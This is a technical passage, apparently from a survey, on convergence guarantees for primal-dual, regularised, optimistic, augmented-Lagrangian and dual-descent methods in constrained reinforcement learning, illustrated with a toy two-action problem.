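The phases are recognisable in larger tasks. In a ball-catching game that limits time spent on the left of the screen, Moskovitz and colleagues found that the agent lingered on the left when the multiplier spiked and ignored balls falling there when the multiplier dropped.

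### Why fixing the multiplier does not help

Fixing the multiplier at its optimal value does not ensure that the policy meets the budget, and assuming that it does is known as the scalarisation fallacy. At λ = 1, every policy in the toy problem scores the same, so the gradient is zero and a policy that starts at p = 0.5 stays there, exceeding the budget indefinitely. A small error in λ is worse, because it drives p all the way to 1 or 0.

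Szepesvári gives the general reason in *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*. With λ fixed, some deterministic policy always maximises the combined reward, even when the only solutions to the constrained problem are randomised policies. Such a solution is one of infinitely many maximisers. In *Reward is enough for convex MDPs*, Zahavy, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2021) prove more broadly that no fixed reward function on states and actions can express the full class of goals that are convex in the occupancy measure, which includes constrained MDPs.

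The policy p = 0.3 is the only one at which a multiplier of 1 would stay constant. A method whose multiplier converges to λ* can therefore still find the right policy. Moskovitz and colleagues stress that in such a method the policy and the multiplier converge together to a saddle point.

Slowing the multiplier down has a similar drawback to freezing it. A fast policy optimises almost fully for each value of λ, so it goes to p = 1 while λ is slightly below 1 and to p = 0 once λ is slightly above. Szepesvári simulated a problem with one state and two actions, using step sizes of 1/k for one variable and 1/√k for the other. Only the variable with the smaller 1/k steps converged. When that was the multiplier, the policy kept swinging between its two deterministic extremes.

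According to Szepesvári, nearly all the papers on learning in CMDPs that updated the policy and the multiplier at different speeds had made the multiplier the slower one. In his simulation, making the policy slower instead brought it to its optimum, but slowly and with oscillations that he found worrying in so simple a problem. In 2020 he knew of no complete analysis of this approach.

### One optimistic player is not enough in general

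An optimistic update replaces the current gradient with twice the current gradient minus the previous one, which bends the path inwards. Moskovitz and colleagues prove that there is a convex-concave game in which no combination of one optimistic and one ordinary player converges in the last iterate. Applying the optimistic update only to the multiplier and training the policy with a standard reinforcement learning algorithm would therefore be convenient, but may not converge in the last iterate.

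Their example is again xy with simultaneous steps. Because the optimistic player also uses the previous gradient, the update has three eigenvalues, which solve

$$z^3-2z^2+(1+2\eta^2)z-\eta^2=0 .$$

The left side is negative at z = 0 and takes the positive value η⁶ at z = η², so one root lies between 0 and η². The product of all three roots is η², so the product of the other two exceeds 1, and the run fails to converge from some starting points. At η = 0.1, though, the distance grows by only about 0.5% in 100 steps, compared with 64% when neither player is optimistic.

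Zhang and Yu derive exact convergence conditions for simultaneous and alternating updates, and with alternating updates a single optimistic player can be enough. In the game xy, the eigenvalues for alternating updates solve z² − (2 − 2η²)z + 1 − η² = 0, whichever player is optimistic, and their modulus is √(1−η²). At η = 0.1, the distance to the solution shrinks by about 39% in 100 steps. So although the lemma rules out a general guarantee, it does not show that correcting only the multiplier must fail in an implementation that updates the policy first. However, Zhang and Yu's conditions cover only unconstrained bilinear games with exact gradients.

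### When the circling is mild or absent

Moskovitz and colleagues argue informally that the policy and the multiplier don't cycle when the budget is at either end of its possible range. With a budget of zero in the toy problem, the violation is never negative, so λ can only rise, and once it passes 1 the policy falls to p = 0 and stays there. With a budget of 1, the violation is never positive, so λ stays at zero and the policy settles at p = 1. There is also no cycle when the policy with the highest reward already satisfies the constraint.

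The outcome is less clear-cut when the budget is only close to an extreme. With a budget of 0.02, the cost in the toy run still loops between 0 and about 0.043. The swing is small in absolute terms, but its peak is again more than twice the budget.

A benchmark's choice of budget can therefore hide the problem. Moskovitz and colleagues found that Calian and colleagues deliberately chose extreme thresholds for the Real-World RL Suite, a set of simulated control tasks, to avoid oscillations.

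Curvature can also stop the circling. Adding μx²/2 − μy²/2 to the game xy gives each player a reason to return to zero whatever the other does. With simultaneous steps the eigenvalues become 1 − ημ ± iη, and their modulus is below 1 if

$$\eta<\frac{2\mu}{1+\mu^2}.$$

At η = 0.1, a curvature of μ = 0.1 shrinks the distance to the solution by 39% in 100 steps, but μ = 0.04 is too weak to stop the policy and multiplier from spiralling outwards.

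Lee, Cho and Yun (2024) prove in *Fundamental Benefit of Alternating Updates in Minimax Optimization* that simultaneous and alternating steps both converge at a geometric rate when the objective is smooth and curved for both players. The number of iterations depends on condition numbers, which compare the steepest curvature, or the strength of the coupling, with the weakest curvature. If all of these numbers equal κ, simultaneous steps need on the order of κ² log(1/ε) iterations to reach an error of ε, and alternating steps need at most on the order of κ^1.5 log(1/ε). Alternating does not produce convergence when the objective lacks this curvature.

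The Lagrangian of a plain CMDP has no such curvature, so an added term has to supply it. In constrained RLHF, the usual penalty for drifting from a reference model supplies some, but only on the policy's side. Li and colleagues warn that the last iterate may still fail to converge there because the Lagrangian remains linear in the multiplier, but their supporting example is bilinear and so has no curvature on either side. If only x has curvature μ, with μ below 2, the squared modulus in the one-dimensional game is 1 − ημ + η², which is below 1 whenever η is smaller than μ. Curvature on one side can therefore be enough if the steps are small, at least when training adjusts the policy directly. Language model training instead adjusts network weights, and the objective need not be concave in those.

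## Convergence proofs that add regularisation

Regularisation can add the curvature that the plain Lagrangian lacks. It usually combines a small bonus for entropy, which measures how random the policy's actions are, with a penalty on the squared multipliers. One parameter, τ, sets the strength of both terms. They damp the rotation but also move the point where training settles, so a convergence proof has to balance these effects.

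### Damping and displacement in the toy problem

In the game xy, curvature terms of strength τ pull both players towards zero, and they stop the outward spiral if the step size η is below about 2τ. Each simultaneous step then multiplies the distance to the solution by

$$\sqrt{(1-\eta\tau)^2+\eta^2}=\sqrt{1-2\eta\tau+\eta^2(1+\tau^2)}.$$

For small τ, this factor is smallest when η is close to τ, where it is about 1 − τ²/2. Halving τ therefore makes training take about four times as long, even with the best step size.

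Strong regularisation would cost nothing in this game, because the pull is towards the solution itself. In a CMDP nobody knows the solution in advance, so the added terms pull towards a uniformly random policy and a multiplier of zero. The regularised Lagrangian of the toy problem is

$$L_\tau(p,\lambda)=p-\lambda(p-0.3)+\tau\Big(-p\log p-(1-p)\log(1-p)+\tfrac12\lambda^2\Big).$$

At its saddle point both slopes are zero, which gives

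$$\lambda=1+\tau\log\frac{1-p}{p},\qquad p=0.3+\tau\lambda .$$

The second equation implies that the regularised solution exceeds the budget by exactly τλ. The table shows how much the excess shrinks, and how much longer training takes, as τ decreases. Its last two columns describe how the entropy-regularised updates defined in the next subsection behave near their solution.

| Strength τ | Cost at the regularised solution (budget 0.3) | Best step size | Rounds to shrink the distance tenfold |
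|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.404 | 0.40 | about 110 |
| 0.01 | 0.310 | 0.047 | about 9,900 |
| 0.001 | 0.301 | 0.0048 | about 970,000 |

Each tenfold reduction in the excess requires nearly a hundred times as much training time. Almost all of the displacement comes from the multiplier's regularisation term. Without the entropy bonus, the solution would be λ = 1 and p = 0.3 + τ, so at τ = 0.1, p would be 0.4 instead of 0.404.

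### The regularised updates

For a general CMDP the regularised Lagrangian is

$$L_\tau(\pi,\lambda)=L(\pi,\lambda)+\tau\Big(\mathcal H(\pi)+\tfrac12\|\lambda\|^2\Big),\qquad \mathcal H(\pi)=\mathbb E_\pi\Big[-\sum_t\log\pi(a_t|s_t)\Big],$$

with a discount factor inside the sum if the problem has one. A plain CMDP may have many saddle points, but this function has only one, (π_τ, λ_τ). One round of the method is

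$$\pi_{k+1}(a|s)\propto\pi_k(a|s)\,e^{\eta Q_k(s,a)},\qquad \lambda_{k+1}=\Big[(1-\eta\tau)\lambda_k+\eta\big(J_C(\pi_k)-d\big)\Big]_{0}^{\Lambda},$$

where the bracket keeps the multiplier between 0 and the cap Λ. Q_k(s,a) is the expected total of r − λ_k c − τ log π_k when the agent takes action a in state s and then follows π_k. The last part of that sum is a bonus for actions that the current policy rarely takes.

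In the toy problem, each update scales the log-odds of the risky action by (1 − ητ) and then adds η(1 − λ_k). The multiplier shrinks by the same factor before the new violation is added, so it gives recent violations more weight than old ones instead of keeping a plain running total.

Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2023) introduced this scheme as RPG-PD (regularised policy gradient primal-dual) in *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs*. (The NPG-PD paper is separate but shares two authors, Ding and Zhang.) For a discounted CMDP with one constraint and exact values, they proved that the policy is within ε of optimal reward and within ε of the budget after on the order of 1/ε⁶ rounds, up to logarithmic factors. They describe this as the first last-iterate rate for a policy-based method that updates policy and multiplier at the same speed.

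### A distance that shrinks every round

Müller and colleagues extended the result to any number of constraints, for episodes of H steps in a known CMDP. (They also have an online version, for an agent that must learn the CMDP as it acts.) Their proof follows one number, a potential that measures how far the current pair is from the regularised saddle point:

$$\Phi_k=\sum_{h,s}\Pr\nolimits_{\pi_\tau}(s_h=s)\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\tau(\cdot|s)\,\|\,\pi_k(\cdot|s)\big)+\tfrac12\|\lambda_\tau-\lambda_k\|^2 .$$

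Without regularisation, and with very small steps, the toy problem conserves this sum of KL divergence and squared multiplier distance. Regularisation makes it decay.

The argument begins with the saddle-point property, which makes the following difference non-negative:

$$0\le\underbrace{L_\tau(\pi_\tau,\lambda_k)-L_\tau(\pi_k,\lambda_k)}_{\text{policy part}}+\underbrace{L_\tau(\pi_k,\lambda_k)-L_\tau(\pi_k,\lambda_\tau)}_{\text{multiplier part}} .$$

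For the multiplier part, the projection argument from the averaged proof still works, and the squared term adds a bonus of −(τ/2)‖λ_k − λ_τ‖². This gives

$$\text{multiplier part}\le\frac{(1-\eta\tau)\|\lambda_k-\lambda_\tau\|^2-\|\lambda_{k+1}-\lambda_\tau\|^2}{2\eta}+\frac{\eta}{2}D' .$$

The policy part is harder because the return is not concave in the policy. The proof uses an identity for the difference in return between two policies: it equals a sum over the states that the first policy visits, where each term compares the two policies' action choices using the second policy's action values. With π_τ as the first policy, the weights on the states stay the same from round to round, which is why the potential uses π_τ's visits. The exponential update then gives a bound of the same form, with KL_k for the first part of the potential:

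$$\text{policy part}\le\frac{(1-\eta\tau)\,\mathrm{KL}_k-\mathrm{KL}_{k+1}}{\eta}+\frac{\eta}{2}D .$$

Adding the two bounds and multiplying by η yields

$$\Phi_{k+1}\le(1-\eta\tau)\Phi_k+\eta^2C,\qquad\text{so}\qquad \Phi_{k+1}\le(1-\eta\tau)^k\,\Phi_1+\frac{\eta C}{\tau},$$

with C = (D + D′)/2. If τ were zero, nothing would contract, and one could only add up the rounds and divide by their number, as in the averaged proof. A positive τ turns the same inequalities into a bound on the current pair. A remainder of ηC/τ survives because the steps are finite. Smaller steps reduce it but also slow the contraction.

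The constant D depends on the size of the action values. The entropy bonus can make these arbitrarily large, because −log π(a|s) grows without limit as the probability of an action goes to zero. Ding and colleagues avoid this by keeping every action's probability above ε₀/A, where A is the number of actions and ε₀ is a small constant, but their method must then solve a small convex problem in every state in each round. Müller and colleagues found that the restriction is unnecessary, because the proof needs only an average weighted by the actions' probabilities, and π(log π)² never exceeds 4/e² (about 0.54). Their update therefore keeps the simple closed form.

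### From the regularised problem back to the original one

A small potential places the policy near π_τ, but the developer wants a policy that performs well in the original problem. Müller and colleagues bridge the gap with two bounds, in which Ξ is the smallest Slater gap among the constraints:

$$\text{reward gap}\le H^{3/2}\sqrt{2\Phi_k}+\tau H\log A,$$

$$\text{violation}\le H^{3/2}\sqrt{2\Phi_k}+\tau\Lambda+\frac1\Lambda\Big(\frac{H^2}{\Xi}+\tau H\log A\Big).$$

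The square root comes from Pinsker's inequality, which bounds the difference between action probabilities using the KL divergence. The remaining terms bound how far regularisation moves the solution. The resulting change in reward is at most τ times the largest possible entropy, H log A.

To bring every term down to order ε, the proof sets τ = ε² and lets the cap Λ grow like 1/ε, so that both τΛ and 1/Λ are of order ε. The constant C grows like Λ², or 1/ε², so the step size η must be of order ε⁶ to keep the remainder ηC/τ at order ε². The theorem then holds after roughly ε⁻¹⁰ rounds, multiplied by a polynomial in the number of actions, the episode length, the number of constraints and 1/Ξ. This round count does not depend on the number of states. Halving the permitted error multiplies the required rounds by about 1,000, compared with 4 for the averaged policy of NPG-PD.

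Part of that exponent comes from a loose step in the proof, which replaces a decaying exponential with its running average and so adds a factor of 1/ε² to the number of rounds. The contraction rate ητ is of order ε⁸, so geometric decay needs only about ε⁻⁸ rounds, up to a logarithm.

The parameters in the proof would also be impractical. For ε = 0.1 in the toy problem, they are τ = 0.01, a cap of 33 on a multiplier whose optimal value is 1, and a step size of about 4 × 10⁻⁷. At the guaranteed rate, the decaying part of the potential takes 230 million rounds to fall by a factor of e. Even if the potential were zero, the stated bound would allow a violation of 0.43, compared with 0.7 for the worst policy in the problem. With the same τ and a step size of 0.047, the distance to the solution shrinks tenfold in about 9,900 rounds once the policy and multiplier are near it.

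The theorem also requires choosing ε in advance, because ε determines τ. A run with a fixed τ approaches a displaced solution and then stops improving, so the developer has to reduce τ to get closer to the original problem's solution. But the guarantee covers every sufficiently late policy, so the exact stopping round no longer matters for deployment.

### Why several constraints looked harder than one

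The term H²/(ΞΛ) is the reason the cap must grow, and it appears only when there is more than one constraint. Suppose π_τ exceeds budget i by v. Comparing the regularised saddle point with a multiplier that puts its whole allowance Λ on constraint i shows that

$$\Lambda v\le \tfrac{\tau}{2}\Lambda^2+\tau H\log A+\big(J_R(\pi_\tau)-J_R(\pi^*)\big).$$

The last bracket is the extra reward that π_τ earns over the best safe policy. With a single constraint it is at most λ*v, so a fixed cap is enough, as in the averaged proof. With several constraints, the extra reward may come from exceeding the other budgets. Müller and colleagues bound this extra reward by its largest possible value, H²/Ξ, and divide by a very large Λ to make it small.

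Researchers disagreed about whether this difficulty was real. Ding and colleagues treated one constraint "for notational simplicity" and said that their theory extended readily to several. Müller and colleagues replied that they saw no straightforward way to extend it, and accepted a rate of ε⁻¹⁰ instead of ε⁻⁶ to cover the general case.

Tran, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Last-Iterate Guarantees for Online Reinforcement Learning in Structured Constrained MDPs*, showed that the growing cap is avoidable. They first bound the regularised multiplier. Against λ_τ, the Slater policy achieves a regularised Lagrangian of at least ξ times the sum of the multipliers, where ξ is the slack it leaves on every constraint. Against π_τ, a multiplier of zero holds the Lagrangian to at most H + τH log A. Since the saddle value lies between the two,

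$$\sum_i\lambda_{\tau,i}\le\frac{H(1+\tau\log A)}{\xi}.$$

A fixed cap slightly above this value never binds. The slope in each nonzero multiplier must then be zero, so π_τ exceeds budget i by exactly τλ_{τ,i}, as in the toy problem. The bound applies to each constraint separately. The displacement is now proportional to τ, so τ can be of order ε instead of ε². By the accounting of Tran and colleagues, this change alone cuts the number of policy updates from order ε⁻⁸ to order ε⁻⁴. The bound still grows polynomially with the number of constraints, but additional constraints do not worsen its dependence on ε.

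The same formula implies that the regularised solution violates any constraint whose regularised multiplier is positive and below its cap, so the error is systematic and always on the unsafe side.

Because the error is systematic, a developer can correct it by training against a stricter budget. In the toy problem with τ = 0.1, a budget of about 0.19 moves the regularised solution to the true optimum, p = 0.3. This sacrifices no reward, unlike the margin needed to protect against an oscillating policy. Ding and colleagues prove more generally that, for small enough ε, some margin gives late policies with no violation and a reward within ε of the optimum. Unlike the earlier zero-violation results, this one applies to the individual policy. The right margin depends on λ_τ, which the developer learns only by training.

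### Parameterised policies and sampled data

The theorems so far assume that a table has a separate entry for every state and that each policy's values are known exactly. Relaxing either assumption introduces an error that the contraction cannot remove, and dividing by τ magnifies that error.

RPG-PD has a version for log-linear policies, whose action scores are linear in a fixed set of features. In each round, a regression fits the action values to those features, and its squared error δ adds a term of order √δ/τ to the potential. The potential must be of order ε² for the reward gap to be of order ε. Since τ is ε², δ can be at most of order ε⁸, which is 10⁻⁸ for ε = 0.1, before constants. The proof still treats a single constraint, and it also assumes coverage, meaning that the training data include every direction in feature space that matters in the states the optimal policy visits.

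*Last-Iterate Global Convergence of Policy Gradients for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Montenegro, Mussi and colleagues, 2024) presents C-PG, one of two methods that cover general differentiable policies, including neural networks. C-PG regularises only the multiplier and updates the policy and the multiplier alternately. In the bilinear game, curvature on one side is enough for convergence if the steps are small. For the policy side, C-PG assumes weak gradient domination, which means that a policy with a small gradient is close to the best achievable one, up to a fixed error. This rules out bad local optima. The method allows continuous states and actions and more than one constraint, and its convergence rate does not depend on the number of states or actions. However, the policy and the multiplier must be updated at different speeds, and Montenegro and colleagues leave a single-speed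 method with the same rates to future work. Mondal and Aggarwal put C-PG's requirement at about ε⁻⁷ samples.

Their own method, PDR-ANPG, regularises both sides and reduces this to about ε⁻⁴ when the policy class can represent everything it needs to. It handles one constraint and a finite set of actions, with possibly infinitely many states. In each round, an inner loop of accelerated stochastic gradient descent estimates the natural gradient from sampled episodes. The estimate's bias falls exponentially with the length of the loop, so a logarithmic number of inner steps is enough. The sampling procedure restarts from a chosen state once for every possible action, which in practice requires a simulator.

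If the policy class is too limited, the final error does not fall below the order of ε_bias^{1/6}, where ε_bias is the squared error with which the class can represent the required updates. Ignoring constants, an ε_bias of one in a million still leaves an error of about 0.1. Mondal and Aggarwal cite results that ε_bias is small for sufficiently wide networks.

A second assumption, Fisher non-degeneracy, fits neural networks less well. It requires every direction in parameter space to change the action probabilities by at least some minimum amount. A standard network with a softmax output violates the condition as stated, since adding the same constant to every action's output bias leaves the policy unchanged. One would have to remove such redundant parameters before the condition could hold. Mondal and Aggarwal also warn that softmax policies may fail the condition when they are nearly deterministic.

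Mondal and Aggarwal's guarantee also holds only in expectation over the randomness of training, so an average excess of ε is compatible with one run in ten ending 10ε over budget. They list a high-probability version and an extension to several constraints as open problems.

### Learning an unknown environment

These parameterised methods all assume that the sampled episodes or gradient estimates are already informative enough, so they do not have to find out which states are worth visiting. Tran and colleagues drop that assumption. Their agent starts with no knowledge of the CMDP and explores by adding a bonus to its value estimates where it has little data. The method allows any number of constraints, and its guarantee for the final policy holds with high probability.

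The proof assumes a linear CMDP instead of coverage. Transition probabilities, rewards and costs are then all linear in known features, so experience in one state carries over to others. A second version replaces the linear model with a general class of functions that must be rich enough to contain the relevant value functions. The policy is log-linear. The exact update would keep adding new value estimates to the policy's scores, so the policy's description could grow with every round. The algorithm instead fits a fixed number of parameters to the new scores. It needs to match only the differences between the actions' scores, because adding a constant to every score in a state doesn't change the policy.

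If this fit has error ε_act, the bound on the final policy contains a term proportional to the cube root of ε_act. More data do not reduce this term. To keep it at order ε, the fitting error must be below about ξε³/H⁵, where ξ is the Slater gap and H is the episode length. For ξ = 1, H = 5 and ε = 0.1, that is about 3 × 10⁻⁷.

With an exact policy table, the algorithm needs on the order of ε⁻⁶ episodes if it reuses all past data and ε⁻¹⁰ if it collects a fresh batch for each update. The corresponding figure for the online algorithm of Müller and colleagues is ε⁻¹⁴. The improvement in the exponent is large, but so are the factors that multiply it. For a table with S states, A actions and I constraints, the bound with reused data is of order

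$$\frac{(SA)^3\,I^4\,H^{16}}{\xi^6\,\varepsilon^6}.$$

With five states, five actions, five steps, one constraint, ξ = 1 and ε = 0.1, the bound comes to more than 10²¹ episodes, leaving out logarithms and numerical constants. Halving the Slater gap multiplies this figure by 64, and doubling the episode length multiplies it by about 65,000. Such a bound guarantees that the final policy converges at a polynomial rate, but a developer cannot use it to decide when to stop training. In simulations by Müller and colleagues, parameters chosen by trial did better than the theory suggested, while the theoretical parameters needed many episodes before regularisation showed any benefit.

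## Convergence proofs by optimism, augmented Lagrangians and dual descent

Regularisation stops the iterates from circling, but it also shifts the point they converge to, and the slow rates come largely from shrinking that shift. Optimistic updates damp the circling by predicting the next gradient, and augmented Lagrangians damp it by penalising the squared constraint violation, both without moving the solution. Dual descent keeps the entropy bonus but updates the multiplier slowly enough for the policy to track it.

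### Optimistic updates

With simultaneous steps, the optimistic update for the game xy is

$$x_{k+1}=x_k-\eta\,(2y_k-y_{k-1}),\qquad y_{k+1}=y_k+\eta\,(2x_k-x_{k-1}).$$

The first equation adds the term −η(y_k − y_{k−1}) to an ordinary step. Since y rose by about ηx in the previous step, this term is roughly −η²x. The extra term in the second equation is roughly −η²y, and together the two terms give a small pull straight towards the solution. At η = 0.1, an ordinary step increases the distance to the solution by 0.5% and the pull reduces it by 1%, so the distance shrinks by about 0.5% per step.

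The eigenvalues confirm this estimate. If we treat the pair as one complex number x + iy, they solve z² − (1 + 2iη)z + iη = 0, and for η up to ½ the larger one has modulus

$$|z|=\sqrt{\tfrac12\Big(1+\sqrt{1-4\eta^2}\Big)}.$$

At η = 0.1 this factor is 0.995 per step, so the distance falls by 40% in 100 steps and tenfold in about 450. Regularisation of strength 0.1 damps the motion about as fast, but it shifts the toy problem's solution over budget. The optimistic correction vanishes once the gradients stop changing, so the pair settles at the original saddle point.

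In safe training, the correction makes the multiplier respond to the trend in the violation. If the violation was 0.20 in the last round and is 0.15 now, an ordinary multiplier update uses 0.15 and an optimistic one uses 0.10. The multiplier therefore stops rising before the violation has disappeared. In the toy run, the policy's first overshoot after its cautious phase reaches about 0.56 instead of 0.65, and the next reaches 0.49. Each cycle of about 62 rounds reduces the overshoot by 27%. While it converges, the policy is still over budget in about half of the rounds.

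### What ReLOAD's theorem covers

Moskovitz and colleagues prove last-iterate convergence for a general form of this update, in which the two players may measure distance differently. The policy side can use the KL divergence, for example, while the multiplier uses ordinary squared distance. The proof combines both players' gradients into one vector field F and requires it to be monotone:

$$\langle F(z)-F(z'),\,z-z'\rangle\ge 0\qquad\text{for all pairs } z,z'.$$

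For the game xy, F is (y, −x) and this product is always zero, so the field neither pulls two points together nor pushes them apart. That is enough for the optimistic method to converge if the step size is below 1/(2L), where L bounds how fast the gradients change.

A second theorem gives a geometric rate, but only if the field is strongly monotone, which requires curvature. The Lagrangian of a plain CMDP has no curvature, so the guarantee for ReLOAD covers convergence of the iterates but not its rate.

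The theorem also concerns occupancy measures, in which the Lagrangian is linear. After each step the method must return to the polytope of valid occupancy measures, which requires the transition probabilities. Anyone who has those can solve the CMDP as a linear program, and Lu and colleagues point out that this takes less computation than ReLOAD.

The version that Moskovitz and colleagues train in practice updates the policy instead. In the tabular case, it multiplies each action's probability by the exponential of a step size times 2q_k(s,a) − q_{k−1}(s,a), where q_k is the action value under the current Lagrange multiplier. With neural networks, the agent keeps a copy of its previous value network so that it can compute both terms on the same batch of experience, because gradients stored from the previous batch would refer to different states. The return is not concave in the policy, so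 the theorem does not carry over, and the only support for neural ReLOAD is experimental. Moskovitz and colleagues name the missing theory for this version as a shortcoming.

### A linear rate for policies

Optimistic policy gradient primal-dual (OPG-PD) works on policies directly, though only on tables. Ding and colleagues introduced it in the same paper as RPG-PD. It keeps two policies, a base policy π̂ and a prediction π. With Q_t for the action values of the prediction π_t at price λ_t, one round is

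$$\pi_t=\mathrm{Proj}\big[\hat\pi_t+\eta\,Q_{t-1}\big],\qquad \hat\pi_{t+1}=\mathrm{Proj}\big[\hat\pi_t+\eta\,Q_t\big],$$

where Proj returns the nearest valid set of action probabilities in each state. The multiplier has a base value and a prediction too. Both policy steps start from the same base. The first uses the old action values to guess where the policy is heading, and the second uses action values measured at that guess. When no projection intervenes, substituting one equation into the other gives π_{t+1} = π_t + η(2Q_t − Q_{t−1}), which is the optimistic update again.

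Earlier proofs for two-player Markov games treat each state as its own small matrix game. This fails in a CMDP because the best action in one state can depend on how often episodes begin in another. Ding and colleagues instead measure the distance to the set of saddle points, weighting each state by how often the optimal policy visits it. They prove that the squared distance shrinks by a factor of 1/(1+C) per round, so it takes on the order of log²(1/ε) rounds for the policy to come within ε of the optimal reward and of the budget.

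Besides the Slater condition, the theorem requires that every state have a positive probability of being the starting state and that all optimal policies visit each state with the same frequency as one another, which excludes problems with two equally good routes. *Learning Deterministic Policies with Policy Gradients in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2025) notes that the result covers only one constraint.

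The constant C is a greater concern than the logarithm because it contains a problem-dependent number c with no known lower bound. Suppose that c = 1 in the toy problem. With the largest step size the theorem could allow, 1/8, C is about 0.00002, and the bound guarantees a tenfold reduction in squared distance only after more than 110,000 rounds. The actual iterates achieve that reduction in about 290 rounds at the same step size. The bound is only loose here, but the theorem gives no way to distinguish this problem from one that actually converges slowly.

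### The augmented Lagrangian

Augmented Lagrangians are an old tool of constrained optimisation. In their paper of May 2026, Lu and colleagues apply them to CMDPs with any number of constraints. For one constraint and a penalty strength β, the function is

$$L_\beta(\pi,\lambda)=J_R(\pi)-\frac{\beta}{2}\Big(\big[J_C(\pi)-d+\tfrac{\lambda}{\beta}\big]_+^2-\tfrac{\lambda^2}{\beta^2}\Big).$$

When the bracket is positive, this equals the ordinary Lagrangian minus (β/2)(J_C − d)². This penalty adds the curvature that was missing from the policy's side of the problem, and it is zero when the policy's cost J_C equals the budget d.

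In the toy problem with β = 5, the policy that maximises L_β is p = 0.3 + (1 − λ)/5. At λ = 1, the only maximiser is p = 0.3, whereas the ordinary Lagrangian gives every policy the same score. More generally, if λ* is positive, every policy that maximises L_β at λ* solves the constrained problem. The scalarisation fallacy doesn't apply here because it concerns fixed rewards, and the penalty in L_β depends on the policy's total cost.

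Each outer round finds a policy that nearly maximises L_β and then adjusts the multiplier:

$$\lambda_{t+1}=\lambda_t+\frac{\beta}{2}\big(J_C(\pi_{t+1})-d+s_t\big),\qquad s_t=\Big[d-J_C(\pi_{t+1})-\tfrac{\lambda_t}{\beta}\Big]_+ .$$

The slack s_t prevents over-correction when the policy is well within budget. Suppose λ is 0.2 and the policy has zero cost, which is 0.3 below the toy budget. Without the slack, λ would fall by 0.75 and become negative. With the slack of 0.26, it falls by only 0.1. In general, λ can fall by at most half in one round, so a single very cautious policy cannot remove the penalty that keeps the next one safe.

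With β = 5 and λ starting at 0, successive rounds of the toy problem give p = 0.5, 0.4, 0.35 and 0.325. The excess halves each time and is below 0.0004 in the tenth round. The policy is never more cautious than the constraint requires, but it is slightly unsafe in every round. A penalty of β = 20 would cut the first excess from 0.2 to 0.05. But a larger β also makes the function more sharply curved, so the inner optimisation needs smaller steps.

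That inner optimisation is the hard part. The gradient of L_β is the gradient of an ordinary return in which cost is penalised with weight [λ + β(J_C(π) − d)]₊. This weight, and therefore the reward, changes with the policy, so standard convergence proofs, which rely on the Bellman equation for a fixed reward, do not apply. Lu and colleagues use projected Q-ascent, which takes the same kind of policy step as OPG-PD but without the prediction, and prove that its error after K steps is of order 1/K.

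After T outer rounds, the final policy's error is of order 1/√T, so reaching an error of ε takes on the order of ε⁻² rounds. Round t must be solved to an accuracy of order 1/t², which takes on the order of t² inner policy updates. The sum of t² up to T grows like T³, so the method needs on the order of ε⁻⁶ policy updates in total. For ε = 0.1, ignoring constant factors, that means 100 outer rounds and about 340,000 policy updates.

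The constants depend heavily on where episodes begin. The proof assumes that each state is the starting state with probability at least ρ_min, and the bound on the inner error contains 1/ρ_min². With 100 equally likely starting states, that factor is 10,000. For log-linear policies the rate is also ε⁻⁶, but the policy class must represent the required updates to within an error of order ε¹⁶, compared with ε⁸ for RPG-PD. At ε = 0.1, ε¹⁶ is 10⁻¹⁶, which is close to the rounding error of double-precision arithmetic.

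With neural networks, a developer can use PPO or another standard algorithm to solve the inner problem, because the changing multiplier requires only estimates of J_C and the usual action values. This is a practical advantage over methods that need an unusual policy update. The outer theorem still assumes an accurate solution to the inner problem, and nobody has proved that PPO finds one.

### Dual descent

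Minimising the dual function D(λ) finds the optimal multiplier but may not identify a policy. In the toy problem, D(λ) is V-shaped, and every policy maximises the Lagrangian at its corner.

Ying, Ding and Lavaei (2021), in *A Dual Approach to Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Entropy Regularization*, round off the corner with an entropy bonus of strength τ. Each price then has a single best policy π_λ, and the slope of the new dual function is d − J_C(π_λ). In the toy problem,

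$$D_\tau(\lambda)=0.3\lambda+\tau\log\!\big(1+e^{(1-\lambda)/\tau}\big),\qquad p_\lambda=\frac{1}{1+e^{(\lambda-1)/\tau}} .$$

The lowest point is now at λ = 1 + 0.85τ, where p_λ is exactly 0.3. Entropy regularization alone changes the multiplier but keeps the cost equal to the budget. In a general CMDP, it also lowers the reward by at most τ log A/(1−γ) for A actions.

The algorithm has two loops. The inner loop holds the multiplier λ fixed and solves an unconstrained problem with reward r − λc and an entropy bonus. The outer loop measures the cost of the resulting policy and updates λ. Once λ has settled, the inner loop runs once more and returns the policy for that λ.

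A nearly correct multiplier may still give a poor policy if τ is small. At τ = 0.01, a multiplier that is 0.01 too low raises p from 0.3 to 0.54. Lu and colleagues show in their October 2026 paper that if D_τ(λ) is within Δ of its minimum, the policy's error is of order √(Δ/τ). For an error of order ε with τ of order ε, Δ must be of order ε³. The curvature of D_τ is of order 1/τ, so plain gradient descent leaves Δ at about 1/(τT) after T rounds and needs order ε⁻⁴ rounds. Ying and colleagues use Nesterov's accelerated method, which carries momentum from earlier steps and reduces Δ to about 1/(τT²), so order ε⁻² rounds are enough.

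With a single constraint, the search is even simpler. The cost of π_λ never increases as the multiplier λ grows, so bisection can find the right multiplier. Ying and colleagues prove a rate of log²(1/ε) for this bisection. *Algorithm for Constrained Markov Decision Process with Linear Convergence* (Gladin, Rudenko and colleagues, 2022) extends the idea to several constraints with a cutting-plane method, which maintains a polytope of candidate multipliers and cuts part of it away after each inner solve. The number of cuts grows with the number of constraints, so the method suits problems with only a few.

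These results depend on strong assumptions about exploration. Ying and colleagues assume that every policy visits every state with at least some minimum frequency, and Gladin and colleagues assume that the influence of the starting state decays at a uniform rate under every policy. The October paper by Lu and colleagues removes the coverage requirement. It also replaces acceleration with a penalty of strength μ on the squared multiplier. This gives the dual function's curvature a lower bound as well as an upper one, so ordinary gradient descent reaches the ε⁻² rate. However, the solution again exceeds the budget by an amount proportional to μ.

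### Why one policy step can be enough

Solving the inner problem again for every multiplier value takes a lot of computation. Lu and colleagues instead take only one inner step per multiplier update, which turns dual descent into a primal-dual method. They use the same regularised objective as RPG-PD but different step sizes, with a large step of (1−γ)/τ for the policy and a very small step, η_λ, for the multiplier.

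Entropy regularization prevents the swings that a fast policy and a slow multiplier produced in Szepesvári's simulation, because it makes the best policy vary smoothly with the multiplier. After a small change in the multiplier, a single step from the previous policy can nearly reach the new best policy.

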